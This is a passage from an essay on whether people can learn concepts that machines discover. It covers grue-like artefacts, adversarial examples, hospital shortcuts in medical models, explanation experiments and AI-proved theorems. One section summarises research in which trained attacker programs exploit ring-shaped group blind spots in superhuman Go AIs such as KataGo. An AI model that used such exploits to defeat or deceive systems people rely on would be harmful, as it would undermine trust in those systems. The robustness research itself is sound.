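AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human text to imitate. It still learned many human chess concepts, which supports Wentworth's view that the world favours certain concepts, but its later layers also contain patterns that nobody has explained. To find out what those patterns are, researchers could train several programs with different designs and different random starting numbers. If the programs all developed the same unfamiliar concept, and it also helped them in variants such as Chess960, Wentworth would be right, but chess would favour a concept that people had missed. If equally strong programs each developed different concepts, more than one set of concepts would allow superhuman chess, and we would have no reason to expect any of those sets to include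 ours.

The evidence is thinnest for models trained on raw biological data. Most features in the protein model ESM-2 match no database label, though many are easy to describe. The natural latent conditions suggest a way to test a feature without first understanding it. If feature 2306 came from a model trained only on amino-acid sequences, researchers could check whether they can also infer its value from a different kind of data, such as laboratory measurements of the protein's surface, and whether knowing that value accounts for the connection between the sequences and the measurements. If both are true, anyone who fully explains that connection will have a concept from which they can calculate 2306. If researchers can infer its value only from the original network's activations, and a copy trained from different starting weights has no similar feature, biologists may never need it.

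## Whether an unfamiliar concept is knowledge or an artefact

Biologists could spend a year learning to recognise feature 2306, only to find that it tracks a quirk in the model's training data. An artefact is a pattern like this, which predicts well in the available data because of how people collected the data or built the model, but fails elsewhere. Teaching people an artefact wastes their time, and relying on it in medicine could kill a patient. Until it fails, an artefact can predict as well as a real discovery.

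### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

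Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. We define "grue" as green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" as blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with those two words would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise", so the date alone is not a good reason to reject "grue". Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because we have always used words like it, perhaps by historical accident. W. V. Quine disagreed, arguing that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust those similarities.

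Neural networks have no such ancestry, so Quine's argument doesn't support their concepts, but it doesn't count against them either. As Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Quine expected mature sciences to replace everyday similarities with whatever predicted best, and networks might find useful patterns that evolution didn't equip us to see.

The edge of a network's training data often has the same role as the date in Goodman's "grue" example. A feature might track pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but the make of the X-ray machine everywhere else. Testing the feature on more X-rays from the first hospital would never reveal the difference.

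### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some of the best evidence about such patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to a picture can be too small for people to notice. In one case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought that networks fooled this way had simply learned noise.

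A toy example shows how an invisible pattern could carry real information. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. In pictures of cats, every pixel is on average 0.03 brighter than normal, and in pictures of dogs it is 0.03 darker. Nobody could see this difference, but the average over all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign identifies the animal 99.9% of the time. The pattern is also easy to reverse. Subtracting 0.06 from every pixel of a cat picture gives it the average brightness of a dog picture, and the change is too small to notice.

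Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real networks use patterns like this. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs, altered each training photograph slightly until the network put it in a different category, and relabelled it with that category. A photograph now labelled "frog" could still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a second network only on the altered photographs and tested it on normal ones.

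| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same new label for a whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the last row, every dog in the training set was labelled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong. This network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns.

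Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels, so information had leaked from the first network to the second. As Buckner recounts, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the information could only have leaked through the invisible patterns. Their reply seems right, because the leaked information would not have helped the second network with normal photographs unless the same patterns were present there too.

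### Buckner's useful artefacts

Buckner accepts that these patterns are more than noise but thinks they could be artefacts rather than features of the world. Buckner defines artefacts as systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light, although the scene contained no glowing disc. While working in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras, which are jagged disturbances of vision, only when cycling through one forest in sunshine, so the auras predicted the forest perfectly even though they were not part of it.

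Buckner uses "artefact" more broadly than it is used here, to include patterns that remain reliable predictors once people understand them. The Doppler shift is an example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might think the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is moving.

A pattern that humans can't see could also be real. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. Buckner therefore wants researchers to classify these patterns and find out what produces each kind.

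*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a kind of feature called a containment, which mixes a useful, stable pattern with a useless, fragile one. Buckner compares containments to grue and would discard them, since the stable pattern alone predicts at least as well. Ilyas and colleagues answer that containments can't explain their results, because a network trained only on the useless pattern would not have learned to classify normal photographs.

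Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pose a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, networks trained with labels on the invisible patterns alone kept about 65% of the accuracy they reached with full photographs. Diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from pictures, kept only 14%. With the visible patterns, the two kinds of network kept 88% and 86%. The invisible patterns are clearly less versatile, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because the researchers had extracted them from a network trained with labels.

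There may be more than one kind of pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are entangled with meaningful ones from fragile patterns that are artefacts of the dataset.

Boge (2024, *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*) thinks Buckner puts too much emphasis on the opportunity in patterns that people can't grasp. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, a network that relies on something real for which scientists have no concept, so that they can predict more than they understand. A network that relies on incidental cues, as Hans did, can also give right answers, so people who can't interpret a network may not know which kind they have.

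### Models that recognised the hospital

Medical models, like the horse Clever Hans, have often turned out to reach right answers by relying on incidental cues. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the combined X-rays from these two sources only by where they came from would predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86.

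Networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 on those from a third. Knowing the hospital helps predict who in the combined collection has pneumonia, but it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of her own patients are ill, because they are all at the same hospital.

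The same thing happened with COVID-19. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Removing the obvious cues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes models that still used cues to the source of an image after researchers had cropped the pictures to the lungs and avoided large differences in patients' ages. One possible reason is that a ward for COVID patients had its own X-ray machine, which left a recognisable signature. (Some of the cues to race in X-rays likewise came from how staff took them.)

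### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

Superhuman performance doesn't guarantee that a program's concepts are sound. In Go, players surround and capture each other's groups of stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that programs far stronger than any human misjudge certain groups that form a closed ring, and can lose them by defending too late. One of the paper's authors learned to exploit this weakness without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

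These programs learn by playing against themselves, and they had evaluated the safety of groups well enough to beat the best human players. If such rings rarely come up in those games, a program can learn a grue-like concept of safety that matches actual safety in familiar positions but not in rings.

Later training repaired the weakness only partly. From December 2022, the developer of KataGo, the strongest open-source program, started a small share of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. According to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, KataGo then stopped losing to the original attacking program. But researchers could train new attackers that used slightly different rings:

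| KataGo version | Steps of search per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the extra training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender. The last defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search, well above the number needed to outplay humans. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a very different one didn't remove the weakness.

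People find all these rings about equally easy to handle, but the programs seem to learn each variation separately. Here humans have a general concept that the programs lack. Anyone who learned from such a program which groups are safe could pick up its mistake too.

### Tests for a genuine concept

No finite set of tests can prove that a pattern will always hold, since a grue-like alternative could fit every result. Tests can still rule out specific ways it could fail.

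**New data from a different source.** If a pattern learned at one hospital still predicts disease at another, it doesn't depend on anything that differs between them, but it may depend on something they share. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on the patient's position will predict well at both. Researchers should therefore pick a source that differs in whatever they suspect the network relies on. Failure is harder to interpret, because even a genuine sign of disease may predict less well where most cases are mild.

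Switching a feature off inside a network shows whether the network uses it. This test is useful because a feature can match a concept closely without affecting the network's performance much. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses an experiment in which removing the units that seemed to stand for a category reduced performance on it by only about 8% on average. But networks use artefacts too, so the test can't show that a feature is knowledge rather than an artefact.

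To tell whether an unfamiliar concept is knowledge or an artefact, researchers have to change the thing they are studying. Migraine medicine would have stopped Buckner's auras without changing the forest. Buckner applies the same reasoning to "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread across a protein that may help networks predict how it folds. If people could use these patterns to produce the folds they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are not mere artefacts. But astronomers can't manipulate stars, and Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to rely on a pattern holding up in many different situations.

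**Rediscovery by other models.** If a quirk has a one in ten chance of arising in any one network, five independent networks would all have it only once in 100,000 times. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* to separate patterns in the data from flaws in a single network, comparing each network with four others that differed only in their random starting numbers. Some altered pictures fooled one network but not the rest. After small random changes, such as rotation or cropping, that network classified about 86% of these pictures correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

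Agreement among networks trained on the same data can't rule out a quirk of the data, because they could all learn to recognise the hospital. Using a different design isn't always enough either, as the Go programs show. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning through self-play is the shared cause in that case. It is best to vary the data and the training method as well, though Buckner warns that researchers often won't know which choices produce which artefacts.

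A mechanism found after a pattern shows why the pattern holds and where it should stop holding. The theory of the Doppler shift explains why a train's horn drops in pitch as the train passes a listener. It also predicts that a passenger on the train will hear no change, which anyone can check. An explanation that makes no new prediction of this kind may be only a plausible story.

Finding the mechanism is easiest when people already know it. Boge describes a network that learned to predict a pendulum's swing and came to represent the damping and restoring-force constants from the physicists' equation. The researchers could recognise these constants because they knew which quantities to compare with the network's activations. They would not have had those quantities if the mechanism had been unknown.

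### Testing feature 2306

The proteins that most activate feature 2306 come from bacteria, yeast and horses, which biochemists have long used because their proteins are easy to obtain. Perhaps the feature marks proteins that are easy to purify, and the training data recorded them as good binders because laboratories got cleaner measurements from them.

Molecule 417's big lead is another reason for caution. Choosing the best of ten thousand candidates favours those that the model overrates, much as someone attacking a Go program looks for positions that it misjudges. If the model greatly overrates one candidate in a thousand, there will be about ten such candidates, and they will tend to rank highest.

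The laboratory can first train models of other designs on binding data that other groups collected with different methods. If a similar feature appears in those models, 2306 is unlikely to be a quirk of one network or one dataset. The researchers can then measure how well proteins from rarely studied animals bind to toxins. If 2306 predicts those results too, laboratories' preference for certain species can't be the whole explanation.

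Next, they could make 50 pairs of proteins that differ in a few amino acids, chosen so that feature 2306 is strong in one protein and weak in the other. They would also need control pairs with just as many changes but no difference in 2306. Suppose the protein with the stronger feature binds better in 42 of the 50 pairs, while the control changes have no consistent effect. Then changing whatever 2306 responds to also changes how proteins bind, which an artefact of the measurements could hardly explain. If binding doesn't change, the model relies on 2306 even though whatever 2306 responds to doesn't affect binding to the toxin.

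To look for a mechanism, the researchers could work out the three-dimensional structure of molecule 417 attached to the toxin. If they find that a particular patch on the molecule's surface binds the toxin, they can predict which other venoms the molecule should and should not neutralise. Without a mechanism, success in the paired experiment would justify using 2306 to design more molecules against this toxin, but the researchers would have much less reason to expect 2306 to work on the venom of an unrelated snake.

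## Whether people can learn what machines discover

If feature 2306 passed all of those tests, the laboratory would know that it tracks something real about how proteins bind toxins, but biologists might still be unable to learn it. The grandmasters' scores are some evidence that people can learn some of a machine's concepts, but that study had no control group.

### Michie's standard

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that requires a control group. Michie called machine learning weak if its predictions improve with more data, strong if the machine also gives its hypotheses in a form people can read, and ultra-strong if it can teach them to people. To count as ultra-strong, the machine must raise people's performance on new cases above what they reach by studying the data alone:

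effect of the explanation = score after the explanation − score after studying the examples alone.

If people average 60% after studying the examples and 75% after reading the explanation, the explanation's effect is 15 percentage points. A negative result means the explanation lowered scores. Playing strength doesn't count towards the standard, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo at the weak level.

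Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first successful test in 2018. They invented a chemistry problem based on a hidden family tree, in which two substances reacted if one was the other's "grandparent". Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.2 after reading the rules a program had learned from the same examples. Another 21 students, who read the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.3, so practice can't account for most of the improvement. However, the students already knew what a grandparent is and lacked only the clue that the concept applied.

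### An explanation that did harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which players compete for territories on three islands. The game has the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into text and pictures.

The rules depend on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two places in a line and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player makes two pairs at once, of which the opponent can block only one, and leaves the opponent with no pairs. To win in three, the player makes a single pair that the opponent has to block and that leaves a two-move win available afterwards.

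The main comparison involved 58 people, half of whom saw the explanations during training. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins and improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, people did worse after reading them (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues suggest that explanations help only within a "cognitive window". People must be able to take in the whole explanation, and applying it must be easier than solving the problem unaided. A one-move win is so easy to spot that a rule saves no effort. The three-move rule has seven parts when written out in full, but people's descriptions of their own strategies suggested they could handle only two to four. People who remember half a rule may do worse than if they had just looked at the board. The researchers estimated these limits from the same experiment they used to support the theory, so the theory needs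 testing in a new experiment. Training also lasted only nine questions, and most adults could surely learn the three-move rule if they had an afternoon.

A good intermediate concept can make a rule simple enough for people to learn and use. A player who has the idea of a pair can see a two-move win on the board instead of searching through possible replies to find it. In this experiment, the researchers gave the idea to both the program and the people. For a concept that only a machine has, finding the equivalent of a pair might be most of the work of teaching it.

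Language models could take over writing explanations, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught 144 people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four supplies one bit of information, compared with an average of 0.54 bits for a test that separates one from seven.

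Some people studied examples alone, some also read explanations by language models, and some read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well on circuits and on two related tasks. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made ones that had worked in earlier experiments. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the experts' explanations worked better than the other two methods on circuits, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons. The machine-written explanations came from models available in early 2025, and newer models may teach better. Researchers would have to test this by measuring what people can do after reading the explanations, because another model's ratings are a poor guide.

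### A strategy that outlasted the machines

People can also learn from a machine by watching it, without any explanation. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a strategy learned this way would survive after the machine was gone. The study placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. All the other players were human.

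Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. A cautious player could collect up to 200 points on every move, for a maximum of 2,000. The moves worth 400 were in a part of the network that players could reach only by accepting three losses of 50. A player who did this at once could score

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

The machines learned this strategy through trial and error in about five minutes. Each person in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without being told whether it was a human or a machine. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, copied each one and then tried the same network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

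Among the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed population, at least one person in the generation after the machines learned it. In nine of the 15, people still used it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine. People in that generation scored on average 229 points more than their counterparts in the human-only populations. In each generation after the first, about 30 to 50% of people in the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood what they were doing.

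Brinkmann and colleagues call the discovery permanently preserved in those nine populations, which goes too far. All 15 populations had it in the generation after the machines, but only nine still had it three generations later, an average loss of about 16% per generation. At that rate, fewer than two of the nine would still have it after ten more generations. The rate would probably be lower outside the experiment, because larger populations lose fewer skills and people normally talk to each other. The experiment did not pass on anyone's written description, though the whole strategy, accepting early losses to reach the biggest rewards, fits in one sentence.

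The experiment therefore shows that a strategy can be very hard to discover but easy to learn. It provides little evidence about complex concepts. The researchers had adjusted the task to produce this combination, because in pilot experiments people found simpler strategies on their own, and strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for them to learn and pass on. People in the first generation also had only six networks to practise on, which made discovery look harder than it might be elsewhere.

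### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score each one:

quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move).

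If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs.

Players also began playing new sequences earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

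Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. The moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, had also improved. Players might have remembered some of these as a program's second choice, but moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Players therefore seem to have learned something general, though the study doesn't identify what. Because KataGo did the scoring, players who picked up its mistakes would also have scored well.

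Other researchers have found smaller or earlier changes. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is compatible with the result from Shin's team, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves and Shin's team studied the first 60. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) warns against blaming AI alone for Go players' openings becoming more alike. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) finds some evidence that the more AI feedback players had received, the less varied their openings were as a group.

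*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. In professional games, this "tension" began to rise around 2008, when earlier Go programs were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since settled at a higher level than before the rise, close to that of the program Leela Zero. But in balanced positions, professionals make more errors as the middle game goes on, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low. Players seem to have learned to enter the kind of complicated positions that programs reach, but not to play them as well as the programs do.

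The remaining gap between the best human Go players and AI may be fairly small. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match between Shin Jinseo, the top human player, and KataGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. He lost the first game and won the next two.

### Teaching doctors to see what a model found

In medicine, people have learned to recognise at least one feature that a model found. Researchers trained a network to use images of colorectal tumours to predict how long patients would survive. One pattern linked to poor survival was clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat cells, which they named the tumour adipose feature.

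L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists could use the feature without the model. Two pathologists studied example images and discussed some practice cases. They then used ordinary microscopes to examine slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

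They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 68% of the time. For comparison, published κ values for spotting cancer in small vessels, a sign pathologists already use, range from 0.23 to 0.28 with standard staining.

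Patients in whom the feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no detectable difference. The pathologists had therefore learned something that was useful for new patients from a different country. The study did not compare them with pathologists who had studied only slides and survival records, so it doesn't meet Michie's standard.

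The feature was also close to what people could find for themselves. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compares it with SARIFA, another sign involving tumour cells and fat, which pathologists had identified without a model. The feature also has a short description in familiar terms, "tumour cells next to fat".

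The cue to a patient's sex in photographs of the retina would be a harder test, because nobody has a phrase for it. Trainees could still practise on thousands of photographs, with the patient's recorded sex as the answer, much as student radiologists learn to see early tumours. If they scored well above 50% on photographs from another hospital, they would have learned a real cue. To find out whether it was the network's cue, researchers could check whether the same photographs were difficult for the trainees and the network. To meet Michie's standard, a second group would have to learn more than the first with the network's help, perhaps by starting with the photographs it classifies most confidently.

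### Understanding the proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than any of these because the learners are leading experts and some of the ideas are new to all of them. The proof assistant Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that anyone has learned from it.

Some AI results have turned out to be easier to understand than they first appeared. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. An internal Anthropic model proved that the exponent can be lowered, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this would reduce the steps by about 1%, even if the new method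 had no overhead, so the result matters almost entirely for what people can learn from it about the problem.

Something similar happened with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

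Strengthening a proof is good evidence of understanding, because it requires going beyond what the machine supplied. The speed of the simplifications also suggests researchers already had most of the concepts they needed. It is less clear how much of the simplifying people did without AI. The new code in the Unique Games proof may take much longer to understand, since even Dana Moshkovitz needed AI to read it.

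Some mathematicians fear that the incentive to understand is disappearing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating the problems as a benchmark.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires an author of each submitted paper to explain the work in a video. According to its committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The requirement should discourage people from submitting proofs they have never read, but an author could recite a script written by AI. Asking the author to adapt the proof to a slightly different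 problem would be a better test of understanding.

### Concepts closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that people may never be able to grasp some concepts. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if people could grasp everything. McGinn thought the link between the brain and consciousness was natural but closed to us in this way. A machine that forms concepts differently might have some that people can never grasp.

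Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading. Monkeys can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, but people do understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer. Language also lets people build an unlimited number of new thoughts from familiar parts.

Dennett's reply is less reassuring about concepts that only machines have. Biologists understand the question "Why does feature 2306 favour molecule 417?" and could follow every multiplication in the network, yet they might never understand what the calculation as a whole means. Similarly, every part of the imaginary storm warning can be understood, but with ten thousand weather stations, the whole is too big for anyone to think with.

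None of the experiments shows that any concept is impossible for people to learn, since people who failed to learn a rule in nine questions might only have needed more time. The experiments don't rule out such concepts either, because researchers mostly chose things they could already describe.

### More discoveries than people have time to learn

Even if people could eventually learn every concept, a shortage of time could leave them as ignorant as cognitive closure would. If each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release took a team of mathematicians three months to digest, all of them would take one team 93 years, or 93 teams one year. There are probably enough mathematicians to do that once. If AI systems produced a similar set every month, new results would arrive much faster than those teams could digest them.

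Other sciences could face the same problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) suggests that thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem. If those systems met Michie's ultra-strong standard, people would need less time to learn each discovery, but they would still have to choose which ones to learn. The venom laboratory might start with features that appear in several models and help with several toxins, since a concept that applies in many places is worth the effort of learning.

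In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) warns that discoveries could be "effectively stranded" in a mass of AI output that no human institution can interpret or use. Carter thinks science needs new institutions to prevent this, and proposes a "translation layer" between human and AI science. It would include new forums where people can store and question AI findings, and AI systems designed to explain discoveries instead of making them. Carter also wants researchers to study communities of AI scientists to see where the AIs' concepts begin to diverge from ours.

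Carter's claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret is too strong. Millions of people have taken metformin, a diabetes drug that Carter uses as an example, without anyone fully knowing how it works. Carter argues that metformin differs because it came out of a long series of human experiments, which an AI discovery may lack. But a laboratory could still run trials on an AI-designed drug. The stronger argument for translation is that people who understand a discovery can apply it to problems the machine was never given.

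A translation layer would have the same weakness as the explanations of circuit testing if its builders relied on other models' ratings of how clear its output was. They could instead give one group of scientists the translations and another the original results, give both groups equal study time, and compare how well each solves new problems.
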